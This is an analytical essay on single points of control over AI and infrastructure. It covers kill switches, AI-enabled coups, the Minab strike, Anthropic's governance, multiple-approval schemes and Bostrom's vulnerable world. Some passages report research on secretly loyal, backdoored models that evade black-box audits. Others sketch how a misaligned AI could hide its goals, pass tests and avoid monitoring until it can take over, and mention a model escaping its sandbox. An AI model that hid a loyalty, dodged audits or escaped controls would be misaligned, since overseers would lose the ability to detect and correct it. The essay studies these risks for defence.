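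On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The company says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Each job has an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whenever the job requests more output. Once someone cancels the number, the software refuses further requests. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions remain valid until they expire.

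OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because all research jobs have to pass through it. Researchers constantly write and change their own experiments, so a stop button in each experiment would be much less reliable. OpenAI also searches continuously for jobs that bypass the system. The control is a good use of a chokepoint, but it would have done little to shorten the September delay, because nearly all of that time passed before anyone gave the order to stop.

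If Control Room fails, the models stop. An attacker therefore cannot free a model by taking the system offline, but could halt OpenAI's research that way.

Control Room covers research but not the public service. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it can already withdraw public models quickly but does not say how long this takes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review at each stage before public release. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

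Pausing also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause did so, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such decisions are easier when only a few companies have to match them. But they cannot stop people from using a stolen model, or an open one that they have already downloaded.

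### When stopping does harm

A design that shuts everything down when in doubt is much less suitable for a public AI service than for a laboratory. Stopping a research job for a day wastes time and money, but a public service may be answering nurses' questions or checking bank payments for fraud when it shuts down. If the fraud checks stop, the bank has to let payments through unchecked or hold them, and holding them could leave people without wages or rent money.

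Staff can go back to working by hand, but they may be out of practice. Doctors at four Polish clinics started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. A 2025 study found that, in procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28% before the change to 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the drop, and the AI was not a language model. Still, a hospital that counts on its staff to take over should probably let them practise without AI.

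Customers could also switch to another supplier, if it has enough spare capacity. If a supplier with 40% of the market stopped and all its work moved to the others, they would have to handle about 67% more work. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, though the companies did not confirm this.

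A narrower measure often does less harm than shutting a model down completely. xAI switched off Grok's public replies without withdrawing the model, and OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. A company can also block one tool, such as the ability to send payments, while the model keeps answering questions. Going back to an older version works only if that version doesn't have the same fault, and poisoned data could have affected several versions in a row. Hospitals and banks would also have to test beforehand whether the older version still works with their systems.

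## AI systems that take orders from a few people

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to obey them, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power, even in established democracies. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize and keep power needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
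2. Sufficiently capable AI could replace those people.
3. A few people may control that AI.
4. So a few people could seize power.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can also control robots. The models of April 2025 fell far short of this. Whoever gave such AI its orders would be a single point of control over work that now depends on millions of people.

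### How many people a coup needs

Some coups have succeeded with very few people, which seems to contradict the claim that plotters need many. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains such cases with an idea from the scholar Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

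These plotters still needed everyone else to stand aside, and afterwards they needed a whole society to keep the country running. One military government in Ghana returned power to civilians because so many people were unhappy with its rule. Plotters therefore need more cooperation to keep power than to seize it. Because others only have to stand aside during the seizure, plotters would not need a whole army of robots. Davidson suggests that 10% of a country's military AI might be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

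Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader needs officials to carry out surveillance or prosecute opponents, and some of them will resign, leak or stall. AI systems would not resist in these ways unless someone had trained them to.

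### Replacing soldiers and officials

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run by 2030. They expect the largest AI company to have enough chips for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. This range is so wide that it shows only that the number could be very large, and the calculation doesn't show that AI will become that efficient.

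Training AI models to refuse harmful requests protects much better against ordinary users than against whoever controls the training. Developers already train models this way, and a model might refuse to take part in a coup where a frightened soldier would give in. But the people best placed to stage a coup could also most easily get around refusals. OpenAI has described research versions of its models that it trains not to refuse, and a chief executive could demand access to something similar. A head of state could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave the legal judgement to their human operators.

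Physical force is a bigger obstacle, because armies need people to drive, repair and supply their machines. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to eventually do this work, and cite an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to under $1. But the estimate covers only cost, and robots can't yet do most of a soldier's job. Davidson also concedes in the interview that a military would use hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs, and that gaining hidden control of them all may be too hard. This objection is strong against a coup by a company but weaker against an executive coup, because a head of state already commands the army and police and may need AI mainly for office work.

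### The Minab school strike

Armed forces already use AI to shorten the work that people do before an attack. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

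One of the targets was a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, most of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but was walled off from it by about 2017. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

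The officials blame the old intelligence, the rush to prepare so many targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on Maven. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes, while in past conflicts it had taken staff hours. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection units, cutting the regional command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the school site, though a review might not have caught the error.

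Others dispute who or what was at fault:

- Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target.
- Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the regional command, says that humans make the final decisions about what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.
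- Former military officials blame humans, not AI, for feeding Maven stale data, as Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports. The same article says that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.
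- A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.
- The US government denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, and has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame.
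- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations accuses the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nothing published shows that AI chose the school by itself. But a human who approves a target can have almost no chance of spotting a mistake. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

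Minab shows how an army can reduce the number of people who examine an order, and so the number who could object to it, while a human formally remains in charge. It is not evidence that AI would help with a coup, since nobody is known to have refused an order that a machine then carried out.

### Who would control the AI

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which control over advanced AI could end up with a few people.

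The first is open loyalty to the leader of an institution. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Because the leader has legitimate authority, a demand for obedience sounds reasonable, particularly in a crisis.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. If AI did nearly all of a company's research, the company's head could have one generation of models build a secret personal loyalty into the next. The loyalty could pass from model to model, and the government or army could eventually buy a system that had it.

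Finally, a few people could have access to much stronger AI than anyone else. They could use it to hack military systems, develop weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre political opponents, even if the army used no AI.

These dangers reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily hide an AI system's loyalty to them, because outside auditors would have weaker tools.

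Competition between developers makes it harder for a few people to have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues note that the number of groups training models near the frontier rose from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. They still expect the field to shrink because of rising costs, possible government centralisation and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months of fully automated AI research as in the previous three years. A company four months ahead would then have a huge lead. This is one researcher's estimate, and a smaller speed-up would leave rivals close behind. Rivals can also act as a check only if they know what the leader's unreleased models can do.

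### Formal control of Anthropic

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, shows how few people can hold formal control of a leading AI developer. Its seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). But the structure in its October filing gives them a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that a majority of the seven directs that share, so four people can decide how it is voted. Each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven could cast about 61% of the votes by voting together.

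The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of the board, so the founders cannot use these votes to do so. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace a majority of the directors. The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic says the arrangement protects its mission from investor pressure. The arrangement also spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of it.

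Even a board with full legal control depends on other people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from staff, Microsoft and other investors, and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The staff had influence because OpenAI needed them, and a threat to leave would be much less effective if AI did their work. This supports the worry about replacing people with AI, although here the staff's resistance protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him.

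Anthropic also depends on outsiders, including Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and could refuse to support an obvious abuse. But these shareholder rules do not determine who can instruct the models from day to day. An employee with the right access could misuse a model without controlling any shareholder votes, as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 showed.

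### Testing for secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty by questioning a model. They used versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

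The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the triggering circumstances, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. An ordinary user would therefore be unlikely to notice it.

The auditors tried five standard questioning methods and collected 30 answers from each model with each method. They received different amounts of information about what to look for.

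| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any method on the three models |
|---|---|
| A model can have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Also which circumstances set the loyalty off | 0% |
| Who benefits, but not the circumstances | 17% |

The 17% was five answers out of 30. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from normal ones under these conditions either. When given both the beneficiary and the circumstances, it elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model produced similar answers in 70% of conversations even without the loyalty, so such answers are poor evidence of a hidden loyalty.

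Auditors could in theory try every combination of beneficiary and circumstances. Testing 100 beneficiaries in 100 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider this search too expensive even for a fairly modest list.

Checking the training data worked best. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 conversations from the training data for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three was. The check probably gave its highest rating to at most half of the poisoned conversations in each sample, but a single correct warning can be enough to start an investigation.

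These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could craft data that looks innocent. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which may do better. In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025, cited by Davidson and colleagues), teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Both results suggest that an audit limited to conversations with the model gives little assurance.

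The loyalty in these experiments was also much narrower than the kind Davidson and colleagues fear, which would require a model to plan and adapt in many situations. Auditors would have more chances to notice a broader loyalty, but a more capable model might be better at hiding it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

### Whether courts and armies would stop it

A company or leader gathering this much power would meet resistance. Courts can block illegal orders, regulators can break up monopolies, and armed forces already look for foreign attempts to get inside their systems. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition cases often take years and that some monopolies are legal. Coup plotters also aim to finish before anyone can organise a response. If AI could keep the economy running, strikes would also lose much of their force.

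This reply works better for heads of state than for company executives. A president can appoint judges and generals and describe each step as lawful. An executive who sent drones into the capital would face the whole state at once, including its AI systems, unless the executive had already compromised them.

Davidson and colleagues give no overall probability in their report. In the AXRP interview, Davidson guessed the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, calling the number "very made up". Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control very powerful AI, but less likely that an executive would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into it, or that this would work. Two uncertain steps at 40% each would give 16%. Davidson added that the figure should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a government could attempt a coup.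 The estimate is a considered opinion about something that has never happened, and choosing 20% for each step would give 4%.

### Takeover without a plotter

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could in principle use the same points of control without a human plotter. If it did most of the work of building the next model, it could pass on its own goals instead of an executive's. If it obtained the credentials that control a fleet of drones or a software update service, the machines would execute its instructions just as they would the rightful holder's.

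Davidson and colleagues argue that secret loyalty closely resembles deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The difference is that someone builds in a secret loyalty on purpose, whereas deceptive alignment would arise by accident in training. They add that a plotter who relied on deceptively misaligned AI might succeed at first and then lose power to it.

The argument that an AI could take over without a human plotter needs more premises, because a plotter already has a motive, a plan and usually some legitimate access. Training would have to give the AI goals that conflict with people's interests and that it could better achieve by gaining power. The AI would have to pursue those goals consistently over long periods, and its copies would have to work together instead of exposing each other. It would also have to pass tests and avoid monitoring until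 it had enough access to succeed.

There is evidence for parts of this route. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training, but they had put the behaviour there themselves. In September 2026 an OpenAI model found a way around its sandbox without anyone planning it, which shows that a model can get past a restriction but not that it seeks power. On the other hand, this route doesn't need a senior person to betray their country or company. Davidson's guess for the chance of an AI takeover was also about 10%.

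### Checks on who can give orders

Using several independent suppliers would limit the damage from one compromised model. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both systems. That benefit disappears if both systems come from the same underlying model, or if the same AI helped to design them. The arrangement also lets either supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems, disable the robots in a war. Designers of nuclear command systems face the same conflict, since the weapons must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise.

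Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties. This rule would help when an order is plainly illegal, such as an order to arrest the legislature. It would help less in a constitutional crisis, when courts and officials disagree about what the law requires, or when a plotter gives the AI false information. It also wouldn't stop a leader who changes the law first. An AI that does nothing when in doubt could still help a small group of plotters, because they need everyone else not to act.

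Dividing authority avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a machine to judge the law. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need their joint approval, perhaps with a judicial veto. The United States lets one person order a nuclear launch because there may be only minutes to respond. Very few orders to use force inside a country are that urgent, so a delay would usually do little harm. The approvers would have to be people the leader can't simply replace.

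AI companies can divide authority in a similar way. Different teams can write a model's rules, prepare its training data and carry out the training, and several people can review the code. A digital fingerprint of the finished weights, stored in several places, would reveal later tampering. Two people could still conspire, and the division would give little protection if copies of one AI did every team's work. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control different stages even after AI can do all the work.

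Audits are most useful against secret loyalty, because the other checks depend on a system doing what it appears to do. The auditors need access to the training data, code and weights, and they should not answer to the executives whose power they are checking. The people who train a model should not see the auditors' tests, since they could teach the model to pass them. Companies may resist giving auditors this much access because they want to protect trade secrets. One compromise is to give internal auditors full access and outsiders less, but internal auditors would find it harder to accuse their own chief executive.

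A determined leader could remove many of these checks. Davidson and colleagues argue that some are hard for a leader to remove alone, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company. They also argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Checks that require little money and time are more likely to last, because a leader will have trouble finding an innocent reason to remove them.

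## Guarding a chokepoint or splitting it up

A government that worries about a chokepoint can guard it or try to split it up. The argument for guarding is that inspectors can watch a few points well, which is why reformers want DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The argument against is that a chokepoint important enough to guard is also an attractive target for attack or abuse. For example, an intruder used the servers of DigiNotar, a company that certified the identity of websites, to impersonate Google.

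The effect of splitting a chokepoint depends on how far each piece can reach. A company that updates a million machines might have a 1% chance of compromise each year. If ten independent companies with the same 1% chance divide its customers equally, the chance of at least one compromise rises to 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). The average number of machines harmed stays at 10,000 a year, because each compromise reaches only a tenth as many. But losing all million at once becomes almost impossible, so splitting is preferable for anyone who fears one catastrophe more than several disruptions.

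Splitting up a chokepoint is a bad idea if compromising any one piece could still harm everyone, as with certificate authorities. Going from one authority to ten raises the chance that at least one is compromised without reducing the damage a compromise could cause. The same is true of DNA suppliers, since a virus made with one company's DNA would spread beyond that company's customers.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of shared defence. One is a weakest-link defence, such as the dikes on a low-lying island where each owner builds along their own land and the sea comes in at the lowest dike. The other is a best-shot defence, such as several batteries firing at a single incoming missile, where the city is safe as long as one of them hits. Money for a weakest-link defence should go to the weakest member. So a government that already has careful DNA suppliers gains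 more from getting a careless one to start screening orders than from making the careful ones stricter.

### What a second approval achieves

Requiring two approvals guards a control point by splitting the authority over it. This is a best-shot defence against bad orders, because one refusal is enough to stop them, but it also makes good orders subject to the weakest link, since one absent approver can block them.

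If each approver has a 1% chance of compromise and the two are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). They are rarely fully independent, though. They may have the same boss, read the same false report or use the same AI model to check the order. If some compromises hit both at once, the chance that both fail is

p = sc + ((1 − s)c)²

where c is each approver's chance of compromise and s is the share of compromises that hit both. With c at 1% and s at a tenth, p is about 11 in 10,000. The second approver then makes a bad order about nine times less likely to pass, instead of 100 times.

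The table extends this to three approvers, on the assumption that shared compromises hit all three and that each approver has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable or refusing a good order.

| Approvals required | Bad orders that pass if compromises are independent | Bad orders that pass if a tenth are shared | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 | 5% |
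| Two of two | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Three of three | 1 in a million | 10 in 10,000 | 14% |
| Any two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

Once a tenth of compromises affect all approvers at once, adding a third mandatory approver stops almost no additional bad orders and blocks more good ones. Reducing that share to a hundredth would lower the chance that a bad order is approved to 2 in 10,000, even with only two approvers. An organisation would therefore do better to give its two approvers different employers, evidence and software than to hire a third.

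If any two of three people can approve an order, far fewer good orders are blocked than if approval must be unanimous, and only slightly more bad ones get through. US missile squadrons use a similar rule, under which any two of five crews can launch.

Machines that engineers duplicated for safety can also fail together from a shared cause. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had fitted each with new oil plugs but no sealing rings. A fourth engine serviced by the same people would probably have failed too.

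### When more guards make a place less safe

The arithmetic assumes that adding an approver doesn't change how the others behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 led experts to urge Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could backfire in three ways. A new guard might be working for the attackers, guards might shirk because they expect colleagues to do the work, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

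Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. The spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful, though nobody can tell whether a smaller group would have found the mistake. Norman adds, as a fourth problem, that the most dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

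Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend heavily on invented numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn changed the model so that each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the force reaches about 92% effectiveness with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness approaches 100%.

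No public data show which curve is right. Bunn also notes benefits that Sagan left out. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably would not be. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how strong they are at a real site. Bunn suggests measuring them in the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already hold.

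Organisations can reduce shirking among approvers by giving each a different job. If one officer confirms who sent an order and another compares it with the original data, neither can skip their own check on the assumption that the other has already done it.

### Central control and local control

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubts that any arrangement of guards can make some systems safe. His *Accidents, Normal* starts from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four things failed together. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have dealt with any one of these failures alone. Together they produced misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

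Perrow argues that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure reaches the next part before anyone can step in. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But in a complex system, only the operators near a fault can work out what is happening, so control needs to be local. Perrow thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to have both kinds of control.

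During the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator could see the whole transmission grid but not the settings of many relays, while each relay responded only to conditions at its own site.

Perrow concludes that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, shrink them or redesign them with simpler and looser connections. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, which they agree often adds complexity. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary parts or allow more time between steps. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

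Dulac and colleagues also describe a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. On American aircraft carriers, commanders keep central control of landings, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort one if they see a problem. This works because the pilot can usually fly round and try again.

The same rule would suit a software release, a DNA order or an unprovoked nuclear strike, because delaying any of them usually does little harm. It is much less suitable where stopping is itself dangerous. Each Iberian relay could disconnect its own plant, and those disconnections spread the cascade.

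A guard who can only refuse requests is also less dangerous than one who can tell others what to do. Someone who took over a DNA supplier's screening department could delay research or let through an order for dangerous DNA, but could not control other suppliers.

### Relying on one product

Splitting has long been disputed in computing. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance put computing at risk because one flaw could affect nearly every desktop machine. They compared it to monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop. According to Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, they wanted to "break the monoculture". The digital rights group EDRi reported that the security firm @stake dismissed Geer, its chief technical officer, over the paper and said he had released it without approval.

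WannaCry and NotPetya later spread through a Windows flaw, much as Geer and colleagues had feared. But using several products has drawbacks too. Staff have to learn and patch all of them, and an organisation that keeps the same secret on three systems can lose it through a flaw in any one. When everybody uses the same product, one repair can also protect them all, as with the DNA screening tools.

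A single supplier can provide some of the benefits of variety. In 2006 Microsoft announced that its next system, Windows Vista, would scramble its code, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The technique puts parts of a program in different places in each machine's memory, so an attack that expects to find them in one place is more likely to fail. Geer felt vindicated but said the underlying risk was unchanged. Scrambling does not protect against a bad update from Microsoft itself, because every copy would still accept it.

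In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a failure or an attack. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to pick from what is left of the same ranking, including its mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would assess the remaining applicants independently.

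Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, two firms each do better by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. The result is about hiring rather than disasters, but it means that competition won't necessarily produce variety, even where variety would benefit everyone. Buying from several suppliers may not produce much variety either, since AI models from different companies share errors.

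### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) takes the argument for guarding much further. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have removed those materials from circulation, and a few people would have used such bombs whatever the punishment.

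Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no authority can reliably settle the most dangerous disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

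If destruction became that easy, deterrence would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city and could not be deterred, or over 8,000 people worldwide. The police would have to catch nearly all of them before they acted. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

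The obvious objection is that whoever ran this system would be the most dangerous single point of control ever built. The system would reach everyone, nobody outside it could check it, and its controllers could use it to find anyone who tried to take it from them. Bostrom accepts much of this, calling a world government a possible "single point of failure" and a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. As with other multiple-approval schemes, this protects less if the parties can be compromised together, for example by a tyrant who could threaten them all at once. Requiring several permissions could also delay the response to an emergency with only hours of warning.

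Bostrom's main reply is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, and that a system built in a panic could be worse than one planned calmly. This is a fair argument for planning early, but a much weaker one for building the whole system before anyone has found the technology that would justify it, because the danger of abuse would begin as soon as the system existed.

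The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this, and he warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression can itself create people who want to destroy civilisation. The example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković proposes limiting totalitarian movements and mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

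A novel is weak evidence. Bostrom had also already estimated that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies one such person would be enough to cause it. Still, universal surveillance could increase the number of such people, which counts against it.

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. This would protect against far fewer dangers than the panopticon, but it would also give the watchers far less power, because they would see orders for DNA rather than everything people say and do.

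### Why infrastructure catastrophes have fallen short

Sceptics point out that experts have warned for decades of catastrophic attacks on infrastructure, yet no cyberattack is known to have caused mass death. One explanation is that such attacks are hard to control. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers who increase an attack's speed, its effects or their control over it usually have to give up some of the other two. NotPetya was fast and very destructive, but its makers lost control of it, and it hit companies in Russia as well as Ukraine.

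People also repair damage and work around it. Maersk's staff took bookings by phone, and operators in California routed power around the damaged Metcalf substation.

Perrow, although best known for arguing that accidents are inevitable, thinks it is very hard to have a catastrophe. The gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of plants could have had such a disaster over several decades, but only the one in Bhopal did. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that were potentially as deadly. Each lacked some other condition for a catastrophe, such as a wind blowing the gas towards a crowded area or people nearby who had no warning.

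*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, asks what would have to happen for a disruption to do permanent damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. In simplified notation, they write the total probability as

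p = c(1 − r) + d

where c is the chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, r the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes, and d the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. They give no values. If c were 10% and r were 99%, the first term would be only 0.1%.

The sceptics' point about repair is a reason to think that r is high. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency procedures can stop a disruption from spreading, but stress that these must still work in the conditions that caused the disruption. Several backups that all need the same telephone network may protect no better than one. Repairs can also get harder as damage spreads, because a communications failure delays repair crews. Maersk recovered with the help of a server that happened to be offline, and Spain used power from neighbouring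 countries that still had it.

Repair has little effect on d, which includes a gradual loss of control with no disaster to recover from. A captured world government or surveillance system could cause such a loss while infrastructure kept working.

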